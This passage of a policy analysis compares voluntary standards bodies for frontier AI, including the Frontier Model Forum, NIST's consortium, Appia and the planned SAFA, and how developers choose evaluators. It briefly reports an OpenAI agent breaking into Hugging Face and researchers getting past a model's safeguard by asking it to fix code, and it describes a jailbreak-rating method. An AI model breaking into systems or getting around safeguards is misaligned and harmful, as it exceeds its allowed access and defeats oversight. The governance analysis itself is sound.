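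The SEC has also proposed to take back a task it had left to the industry. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which share prices fell and recovered within minutes, the SEC ordered the creation of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that investigators use to detect insider trading and market manipulation. The database is run by an organisation that FINRA oversees, and the industry has long argued about who should pay for it. Under the proposal, made on 20 November 2026 and described in CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, exchanges and brokers would report the data to the SEC or a body it chose, giving the SEC direct control.

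## Which bodies set voluntary standards for frontier AI?

American brokers have to join FINRA, but AI developers do not have to join any comparable body. As of December 2026, they can choose among at least seven bodies that write standards, tests or guidance for AI, and they have made separate promises to governments. FSC gives civil society a veto over its rules, but none of these seven bodies does, and most of them cannot certify that a particular model is safe.

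| Body | Founders | Money | Who decides | Civil society's role | Output and users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | ISO and IEC, 2017 | National standards bodies, sales of standards | National bodies, one vote each | Seats in national delegations; some groups comment without a vote | ISO/IEC 42001, which AI companies use for certificates |
| JTC 21 | CEN and CENELEC, 2021 | National standards bodies, EU grants | National bodies, with weighted votes | As in SC 42, with EU money for consumer and union groups | Draft standards for makers of high-risk AI systems |
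| NIST AI Consortium | NIST, 2023 | US government, members' own staff and data | NIST | Members on the same terms as companies | Test methods and drafts for other standards bodies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023 | Member companies' fees | A board of member companies | Comments and expert meetings | Reports and a rating method for developers |
| Partnership on AI | Large technology companies, 2016 | Companies and foundations | A board from inside and outside industry | Membership and board seats | Guidance that companies may follow |
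| MLCommons | Companies and academics, 2020 | Mostly members' dues | Its members and board | Places in working groups | Benchmarks for chip makers and developers |
| Appia Foundation | 13 companies, 2026 | Its members | A steering committee | A planned advisory board | Assessment criteria, still in draft |

### Where countries vote

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical technology, set up a joint committee called SC 42 to write international AI standards. The national standards body of each participating country casts one vote. A draft needs the support of two thirds of the participating countries that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are against it. If 30 countries vote, with 22 in favour and 8 against, the draft has its two-thirds majority but fails because 8 is more than a quarter of 30. Companies have no vote,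 so they send engineers to the national committees that decide how each country votes.

SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct faults, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. The standard does not limit a model's capabilities, so two developers can hold the same certificate while accepting very different risks. In the terms Judge-Lord and colleagues used for forestry, it has a wide scope but low prescriptiveness.

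JTC 21 is the equivalent committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission asked it for standards that companies can use to show that high-risk systems, such as hiring software, comply with the EU's AI Act. General-purpose models come under a separate Code of Practice, so JTC 21 affects frontier developers mainly through the products that other companies build on their models.

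### A consortium that dropped "safety" from its name

NIST, the US government's standards institute, announced an AI Safety Institute Consortium in 2023 and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026. NIST says the original consortium had more than 280 organisations. According to MeriTalk, they included non-profits and state and local governments as well as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

The consortium changed its aims along with its name, and it now also promotes the use of American AI technology. The National connects the change to President Trump's AI action plan and to the Republicans' 2024 promise to repeal President Biden's order on AI. Some of the safety work survived, since NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security. But a consortium run by a government agency can change direction after an election, whatever its members want.

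One of its six task groups produces "zero drafts", which are early but fairly complete texts that NIST then submits to private standards bodies. Consortium members can therefore influence a standard before a committee like SC 42 starts to debate it. A committee that receives such a draft will often edit it instead of starting again, so a non-profit with little money might have more influence through a few months in the task group than through years in the later committee.

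### What the developers run themselves

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-led body. Its *Our mission* describes a non-profit that member companies fund through fees and oversee through their representatives. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only companies that develop or deploy frontier models on a large scale can join, which excludes civil society groups and most firms that use AI.

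Members of the Frontier Model Forum also have to meet safety conditions. In 2024 they had to show that they had review processes that could delay or suspend a model's release, and that they supported outside evaluations. The Forum did not say how dangerous a model must be before a company has to hold it back.

Its publications, including reports on assessing dangerous capabilities, on safeguards and on third-party assessments, follow the same pattern. They can help a developer design its own process but commit it to very little. In late 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. The method scores each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Companies could use these scores to compare their results for the same jailbreak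 and to fix the worst faults first.

A shared scale for rating jailbreaks is the sort of technical standard on which developers' interests and the public's largely coincide. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* invites outside comments until 21 December 2026, and the Forum will review them in consultation with its members. Nobody yet knows how reliable the method is, but the Forum also plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings.

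Civil society has less access to the Forum's information-sharing work. The Forum's mandate covers exchanges between industry, civil society and government, but its March 2025 agreement on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities is between member companies. They have an obvious reason for secrecy, since a detailed description of a weakness could help an attacker. But as with INPO's reports on nuclear plants, outsiders cannot check what the companies learn from one another.

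The Forum has also taken over the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund paid for by developers and philanthropists. The fund's second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, managed the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. Some of the people best placed to criticise the developers' tests may therefore seek grants from a body that the developers control.

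The Appia Foundation has a wider membership. The Linux Foundation launched it in June with 13 founders, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, industrial companies such as Siemens, two firms that assess AI systems, and Armilla AI, which insures them (Linux Foundation, 2026). Anthropic, Meta and xAI were not founders. Appia plans to turn general standards like ISO's into criteria that an assessor can check.

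Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* uses a recruitment tool to explain the problem. One company builds the language model, a second adapts it to judge candidates, a third connects it to the employer's computers, and the employer chooses the settings. Under Appia's plan, each company would provide evidence for its own part, and the others could rely on it without repeating the tests. This would save a lot of work, but a weak assessment of the language model would also affect every product built on it.

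Clubic also points out that the founders are writing rules they will have to follow themselves. The assessors and the insurer have an interest in clear criteria, which would make their services easier to sell. They may want stricter criteria than the developers do, since an insurer loses money if a certified system causes damage. No founder represents the job applicants the recruitment tool rejects. The Appia Foundation says it will form an advisory board with academics, governments and civil society, but only members write the specifications.

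Another industry group reflects a disagreement over open models and safeguards. In July 2026 Nvidia and 36 other organisations founded the Open Secure AI Alliance to share open-source security tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not founders (Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*). An OpenAI agent had just broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Safeguards on closed commercial models stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, so it used an open Chinese model. Nvidia concluded that defenders need open models, while developers of closed models have a commercial reason to treat strong safeguards as good practice. Each side can found a body that favours its own product, much as the timber industry founded its own forest schemes.

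### Two bodies with members outside industry

The Partnership on AI comes closest to the multistakeholder model. Its board began with equal numbers of company and non-company seats. Its guidance on releasing powerful models recommends different precautions for different models and kinds of release, but the Partnership does not audit whether companies follow it. The Partnership's *European Steering Committee* describes a newer group of people from academia, civil society and industry that advises the Partnership on strategy. Access Now's resignation from the Partnership in 2020 had already shown that such advice does little to bind companies.

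MLCommons measures how AI systems perform. Its first benchmarks measured the speed of computer chips, and in December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests a chatbot with thousands of prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Developers cannot train their models on the prompts that MLCommons keeps hidden, so a good grade is harder to fake than a good result on a published test. The hazards are mostly those that ordinary users might come across in conversation, so a model could score well and still be able to help an expert attack a power grid.

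### Who has the time and money to take part

In a January 2025 report, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55 per cent, or about 79 people, came from companies and consultancies and 9 per cent, or about 13, from civil society. National bodies hold the votes, but these members draft the text, and company engineers are unlikely to give their national bodies the same advice as consumer advocates would.

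The cost of taking part explains some of the imbalance. Some national standards bodies, including Germany's, charge companies for a seat on a committee, while Britain's does not. An expert's time usually costs more than the fee. Someone who gives one day a week for three years spends about 140 working days on one committee. At an illustrative rate of €500 a day, that comes to €70,000, which is negligible for Google but perhaps a year's salary at a small NGO. The EU pays groups such as the consumer organisation ANEC to take part in European standards work, but a few funded experts cannot follow every working group.

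The Frontier Model Forum is far more expensive. Its revenue in the financial year 2025 was $3 million, or an average of $500,000 from each of the six companies on its board if they provided all of it. Members must also commit to three years of support. A foundation could not join even if it could afford to, because it does not develop frontier models.

NIST's consortium asks for expertise, products, data or models, so a small organisation with good researchers can join. But joining limits what it may say. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members may describe their part in the consortium only in fixed wording, though they may reshare what NIST has published. NIST also tells members who plan an opinion article to submit the draft for clearance, presumably when it concerns the consortium.

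Without the rule, companies could use their membership as an endorsement, and the fixed wording says that NIST endorses no product. But the rule also applies to critics, so an NGO that thinks a NIST task group is going wrong can object in the meeting but may have to leave before it can tell anyone else. Global Witness and its allies, by contrast, could attack the Kimberley Process in public while they were still part of it.

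Nearly 1,000 people registered to help draft the EU's Code of Practice in 2024 and 2025, and independent experts chaired the work. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, complained in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access because they could attend separate workshops with the chairs. Civil society groups had to rely mostly on large online meetings and written comments.

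The Commission defended the workshops by saying that developers were the main companies the Code would apply to. It also promised to share minutes with the other participants. Developers know better than anyone whether a testing requirement is workable, so the chairs had good reason to ask them. But the other participants could read the minutes only after the discussion, when it was too late for a consumer group to challenge a claim that some safeguard would cost too much.

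The developers did not get everything they wanted from their separate access. The final Code still asks signatories to bring in outside evaluators for the riskiest models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Researchers would have to compare successive drafts with the minutes and written comments, and see whose requests the chairs accepted, to measure the effect of the workshops.

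### Who promised what

The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025 most large Western developers had signed all of it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright chapter an overreach. Meta did not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for less detail. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page text with four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all this.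 The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

Administration officials and the companies added dates on 3 December. CNA reported that the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would have the internal team and the external auditor in place and announce how they would introduce controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The dates make it easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it is hard to tell from them how strict the controls are, because each company can apparently write its own minimum.

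The US government also tests some models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give early access to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests models for cyber, biological and chemical risks. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports more than 40 completed assessments. CAISI pays its own testers, so it does not depend on developers' fees, but it has no permanent basis in law. Its previous director lost the job after four days, and White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic.

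| Developer | Frontier Model Forum board, 2025 | Appia founder | EU Code of Practice, August 2025 | White House Accord | CAISI testing agreement, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | All | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | No | All | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | All | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | All | No | Not named |
| Meta | Yes | No | None | Yes | Not named |
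| xAI | No | No | Safety and security only | Yes | Yes |

Meta's choices look most like forum shopping. It refused a detailed code that a regulator would use and later signed a two-page accord with no legal force. xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters. Other gaps in the table are weaker evidence of forum shopping, because the White House may not have invited Microsoft or Amazon, and a company can join Appia later.

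Most developers have joined several bodies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* names nine standards forums that the company takes part in, including SC 42, NIST's consortium, the Frontier Model Forum and Appia. Joining many bodies is an easy way for a company to prepare when it does not know which standard governments and customers will adopt. The company can also put its effort into whichever body is moving in a direction it likes, and outsiders who see only a list of memberships cannot tell where that effort goes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning another forum, SAFA, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

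Some of the rules are secret. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the US government was negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, following an executive order in June. By September the White House had a voluntary security framework but had not published it. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had asked for its release. Publishing parts of the framework might help attackers, but if all of it stays secret, customers can learn almost nothing from a developer's claim to have followed it, because they can't know whether it is strict.

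### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had said it would set up a similar programme. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become embedded assessors, with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. They may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information.

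Researchers complained that this was much less than Altman had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts its assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. This rule would give employees a reason not to report problems that managers have ignored.

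OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, had been its technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak may have a grievance, but the restrictions he objects to match those Apollo described.

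The assessors still see things that earlier outside testers did not, such as parts of the training process. But OpenAI and its assessors agree on which questions the assessors will answer and what access they will get, whereas an FSC auditor checks a forest against a published standard. The assessors may therefore be correct that OpenAI handled one risk well without having examined the risk that mattered most.

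### How a developer could show that a model was safely tested

The Frontier Model Forum, the Partnership on AI and NIST's consortium do not issue certificates for models, and Appia is still writing its criteria. That leaves six main routes for a developer that wants to convince a bank, an insurer and the public that it tested a new model properly.

| Route | What the developer has to provide | What a good result would show | What the developer can choose |
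|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Procedures and records | The company manages AI systematically | The certifier |
| AILuminate | The model's answers to hidden prompts | The model seldom gives harmful answers in ordinary use | Whether to seek and publicise a grade |
| CAISI | Access before release | Government testers examined some severe risks | Whether to take part |
| EU Code, safety chapter | A risk framework and a report to the EU's AI Office | The company made specific commitments that a regulator can check | Whether to sign |
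| White House Accord | Internal controls and access for an auditor | An auditor judged that the controls work | The auditor and, apparently, the minimum standards |
| Embedded assessors | Agreed access to models, processes and staff | Outside researchers checked certain claims | The assessors, the questions and the redactions |

The bank might accept ISO/IEC 42001 because its purchasing staff already know ISO certificates. The insurer would want to know how likely the model is to cause a large loss, which neither that certificate nor an AILuminate grade measures. For severe risks, the developer needs CAISI, the Code, or an outside evaluator with deep access.

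A developer has less freedom to refuse CAISI's tests or the EU's Code of Practice than their voluntary status suggests. A developer that refused the tests would stand out, since five of its competitors have agreed to them. A developer that sells in the EU has to meet the AI Act's requirements whether or not it signs the Code, so refusing to sign mainly changes how it proves compliance.

In practice, the developer chooses who examines the model, which questions they ask and how much of the findings to publish. Few people can judge how strict an AI evaluator is, unlike the users in Lerner and Tirole's model, so the developer can pick a lenient evaluator, or give a strict one a narrow question, and lose little credibility.

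A developer could also try several evaluators. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of missing it. A developer that hires one evaluator and publishes the result will get a clean report 30 per cent of the time. If it privately hires three whose mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one misses the fault is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. By publishing only a favourable report, the developer more than doubles its chance of passing without making the model any safer. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has done this, but the practice depends on secrecy and so would leave little evidence.

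If developers had to announce each evaluation before it started, they could not withhold a report unnoticed. OpenAI has proposed that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools it had, how they drew out its capabilities, what resources they used and how they checked their results. These disclosures would help readers judge a published report, but would not reveal whether the developer had asked another evaluator first.

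## What standards authority are Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planning?

SAFA would write rules for the companies that build the most capable AI models, and those companies would run it. It is modeled on FINRA, which answers to the SEC, but as planned in September 2026, SAFA would answer to no government agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight and went ahead without it when the plan stalled inside the Trump administration.

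### Hassabis's proposal

The plan followed a dispute in June 2026. Days after Anthropic launched two models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US commerce secretary put both under export controls. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said they did so simply by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic thought the government was overreacting but had to switch off both models worldwide. TechCentral reports that access returned about two weeks later, after negotiations that Anthropic said had followed no established rules. Eastland and Cook report in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that OpenAI also made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its next model.

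On 14 July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis, proposed a permanent body under federal oversight to test models before release. The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set a threshold above which any model would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin. Developers would share these models with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the testing had proved reliable, a Frontier-class model would have to pass before its developer could offer it in the United States.

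The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, attempts to get round safety restrictions, and signs of deception. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests involving national security. The body would consult developers on the first tests, but Hassabis wanted it to write its own later and keep them hidden. In an emergency, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid specialists and a lot of computing power.

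Reports differ on who would control the board. Hassabis wrote only that it would include independent technical experts and people from the open-source community. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), based on an interview with him, describes a board with an independent majority that would include winners of the Turing Award in computing, as well as industry and government. Fortune (2026) presumed that the developers would have seats.

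Two outside experts on a board of 15 would fit the essay's wording, but an independent majority would require eight. Eight academics could outvote the companies, which would make the body multistakeholder even though industry funded it. Much would still depend on the definition of "independent", since several Turing Award winners have worked for AI companies.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the proposal within a day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which would have the power from the start to block a model's release (Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)). Congress would probably have to pass a law to create such an agency, whereas a voluntary body could start much sooner. Hassabis told Axios he wanted his to be working before the end of the year.

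A standards body, whether voluntary or mandatory, might not have prevented the June shutdown. TechCentral points out that the government would keep its export-control powers, so it could still block a model that had passed every test.

### The Treasury plan and the stalled order

That same week, Eastland and Cook reported that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI that would report to the SEC. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The White House chief of staff was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet reviewed it. These details come from unnamed people. A White House official said only that the administration was considering several proposals.

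The SEC has no obvious expertise in testing AI models, but the plan was partly a response to banks' fears about AI-assisted hacking. The plan would have given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. Banks buy AI models and are also targets of attackers who use them, so they might have pressed for stricter tests than developers wanted. Reports about SAFA have not mentioned a comparable role for customers.

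On 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said that industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, citing two people who had seen a draft, that officials then circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation. By 28 August *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) had also reported that progress had stalled. The draft order was separate from the June 2026 order that led to talks on voluntary release standards, and it is unclear how much of the Treasury plan the draft contained.

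The draft did not get enough support inside the administration, though the reports do not identify who blocked it. Some of the president's advisers had publicly opposed this kind of regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, had complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that approves models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

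The White House also told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, which relays The Information's reporting. Other large companies could therefore delay the plan by withholding their agreement.

### From public talks to reported details

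The three companies had begun discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for developers to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) reported that the companies were still considering a self-regulatory body at that point.

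On 24 September The Information reported, again citing unnamed people, that the body would be called SAFA, would have no government oversight and aimed to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) repeated the story in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but noted that her publication had not verified it. The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Asianet Newsable. Claims about what SAFA would do and who might lead it therefore rest on a single outlet's sources.

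| | Hassabis's essay, July | Treasury plan, July | Draft executive order, August | SAFA, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | US government | SEC | Unclear | None |
| Testing | By the body, with federal agencies | Vetting of models, with industry input | Unclear | By third parties, and possibly by SAFA |
| Legal force | Voluntary, then required for the US market | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
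| Basis of the account | Signed essay | Unnamed people | Two unnamed people who saw a draft | Talks confirmed by OpenAI, details from unnamed people |

### The four reported functions

SAFA's first task would be to support outside organisations that test models before release. Its value would depend on what "support" means. SAFA could assign evaluators or make developers register every evaluation in advance, which would stop them from publishing only the most favourable report. If it only published a guide to good testing, developers could still choose which results to reveal.

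The authority would also write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. These would have to specify whether developers must report failed break-ins, how quickly they must report, and who can read the reports. A rule that covered only successful attacks would miss many early warnings. Companies could learn from confidential reports, but the public and the victims might never see them.

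A third function would be to define how the companies' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice. Several of these are vague, such as Altman's promise of "employee-like access" for outside evaluators. SAFA could specify which documents evaluators may read and whether employees may speak to them freely. But the companies would then be defining their own promises, and could choose definitions that matched what they already did.

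Finally, SAFA would set qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories, a role similar to ASI's checks on FSC's certifiers. Besides requiring technical skill, SAFA would need to limit how much an auditor may earn from a single client, because auditors depend on their clients' fees. It might also need rules on when an auditor's staff may go to work for a company they have audited.

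The companies may choose their first auditors before SAFA issues its auditor qualifications, because the White House Accord's deadline for hiring external auditors is 31 December 2026. It might then be awkward for SAFA to adopt a rule that disqualified an auditor already working for one of its founders.

### What the companies had not settled

The most contested question was whether SAFA should test models itself. Asianet Newsable reports that some members of the working group wanted it to, because they thought CAISI, the US government's testing centre, lacked the resources to examine frontier models thoroughly. SAFA could probably pay for more staff and computers, but CAISI is better placed to work with officials who hold secret information about weapons. CAISI could therefore test for biological and nuclear risks, and SAFA for the rest.

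Two testers could also disagree. If CAISI found a serious fault in a model and SAFA did not, the developer could show its customers the favourable result. To prevent this, the two bodies would have to agree in advance on whose finding counted, or agree to publish both. Hassabis's original plan avoided most of the problem because the body would have worked with federal agencies on national security tests.

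It is also not known whether the three companies have invited Meta, Microsoft or xAI, or what members would have to accept. Meta has refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so the founders can't assume it will agree. A body without Meta could still set rules for the other developers, but the White House might not regard its rules as industry consensus.

The companies also haven't said which models would count as frontier. Hassabis wanted thresholds that the body would update regularly. Suppose the leading models score 100 on the benchmarks this year, a smaller company's model scores 75, and the threshold is 90. Next year the leading models score 130 and the smaller company's model scores 100. If the threshold stays at 90, the smaller company has to submit its model for testing. If it rises to 120, the smaller company is exempt, even though its model scores as high as the ones that seemed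 dangerous enough to test a year earlier.

A threshold that rises with the leading developers protects small companies from the cost of testing. With a fixed threshold, testing continues to cover the same dangerous abilities as those abilities spread. The leading developers might like either option. A rising threshold brings prestige, which Hassabis expected to attract companies, while a fixed one imposes costs on competitors as they catch up.

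Stan observes that no account sets out SAFA's enforcement powers either. Unlike FINRA, SAFA could not put an expelled member out of business, so that developer could keep selling its models unless customers or insurers insisted on membership.

Civil society has no confirmed role. The reports mention no seats for NGOs, unions or consumer groups, though they don't rule them out. The people under discussion for senior posts come mostly from government, business and AI research. Krishnan was reportedly a candidate for chief executive, as was Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office under President Biden. The shortlist for chair reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an investor.

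Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was reportedly a possible scientific adviser. So was Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know a great deal about testing models, but each would have a conflict of interest. METR might want SAFA's approval as an auditor, and Christiano has ties to OpenAI, which SAFA would cover.

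### Status in December 2026

As of early December, there is no confirmed public report that SAFA has launched. The target period runs into early 2027, so the lack of a report does not show that the companies have abandoned the plan or missed their deadline. In September, some company representatives were still optimistic about an eventual relationship with the government.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have made other commitments. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, a report on the 3 December meeting about the White House Accord, does not mention SAFA. The accord could become a starting point for SAFA's rules. It could also make SAFA seem less urgent to the companies, since they can set standards through the accord too.

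The three companies do not always choose the same forum. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", whose signatories promised to develop and follow common technical standards. Six governments, including Canada's and France's, also signed, but Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

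### Cohere's charge of a cartel

On 13 September Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting", as quoted in The Straits Times. He wrote this before OpenAI confirmed the talks and before anyone had reported SAFA's functions, so he was criticising coordination among the leading companies rather than SAFA's design.

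Cohere later signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. That fits Gomez's stated position, because the call included governments and some of the leading companies' competitors. Cohere also has a commercial interest in weakening rules that its larger competitors write, though its complaint may still be correct.

One reply is that Hassabis wanted to exempt non-frontier models built by start-ups and universities. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes this as a way to avoid the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to hold back smaller competitors. But a smaller company would lose the exemption once it became good enough to threaten the leaders, which is when Gomez's concern would matter most.

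Federal supervision would have been a better answer to the cartel charge, because a public supervisor could reject a threshold or test that served mainly to exclude a competitor, as the SEC can reject a FINRA rule. The companies may have lost that supervisor against their wishes, but the charge is harder to answer without it. They could give some reassurance by publishing their membership criteria and letting an independent panel hear appeals.

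Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, have a particular reason to care who writes the tests. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can monitor users and fix a fault after release, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model. An open model could therefore fail a test that gave credit for monitoring, even if it was no more capable than a closed model that passed.

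There is a real safety reason for treating open and closed models differently, since a dangerous open model would stay available after its developer discovered the danger. But it is hard to separate that reason from closed developers' commercial interest in the different treatment. Hassabis offered the open-source community seats on the board, but no report has confirmed similar seats at SAFA.

Countries without frontier developers have even less influence. TechCentral, a South African publication, objects that Hassabis's plan gave African governments no say in a body that could decide which models reached their markets. Hassabis hoped that the American body would lead to shared international standards, but other countries would then be negotiating over existing rules.

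Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has separately objected to the lack of compulsion. He argued that international bodies on banking and money laundering had worked because countries that ignored them faced consequences. Voluntary compliance, he said in a remark quoted by TechCentral, makes the outcome "only a suggestion, not a standard". Hassabis's plan partly met this objection because its tests would later become compulsory. The reports about SAFA mention no later compulsory stage.

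### Antitrust law and the request for a waiver

Competitors who cooperate on standards can break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements that restrict competition. *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a private association's code for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes for wiring had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes, which failed by four votes. The US Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying protected from antitrust liability, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

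SAFA's reported functions carry different levels of legal risk. A shared form for reporting incidents restricts nobody's sales, but an agreement to delay new models would limit what customers could buy. Rules on auditors fall in between, because they could improve audits or shut out an auditor the founders disliked. There is no report that SAFA would coordinate a slowdown, but Hassabis's original proposal included that power, and Amodei called for a slower pace in September.

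Government supervision would have helped SAFA defend itself against antitrust claims too. American courts have sometimes exempted stock exchanges from such claims over rules that the SEC supervised. Without a law or supervisor of that kind, SAFA would have a weaker defence. Even if federal agencies promised not to sue, an excluded competitor could still bring its own case.

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked towards voluntary standards. The wording suggests a waiver from antitrust law, the main legal obstacle to such conversations between competitors. Bessent treated it as a request for a broader exemption. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reports that on 15 September he urged Congress not to exempt AI companies from liability for harm caused by what they build.

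An antitrust waiver would let companies discuss a dangerous fault without risking an antitrust lawsuit, but people harmed by the fault could still sue. A liability exemption would take that right away. Bessent may have confused the two, but he had some reason to be suspicious, because OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI.

Bessent also warned against "regulatory capture", two months after he reportedly helped to develop the Treasury's plan. The positions are compatible if he was concerned about who would be in charge, since that plan put the SEC above the industry's body. He also argued that companies have the best reason to be careful when they are liable for the damage they cause. An industry standard could weaken that incentive even without an exemption from liability, because American courts often accept compliance with industry practice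 as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive proof.

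## Would an industry standard for frontier AI displace, complement or undermine multistakeholder standards?

SAFA would not compete with an equivalent of FSC, because the closest things to a multistakeholder standard for frontier AI are some guidance, several drafts and a European code that a regulator uses. But an industry body could still draw away the people, money and information that a stronger multistakeholder standard would need. A standard can fail at this early stage, as Do Not Track did while it was still a draft with no users.

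### Evaluators, access and money

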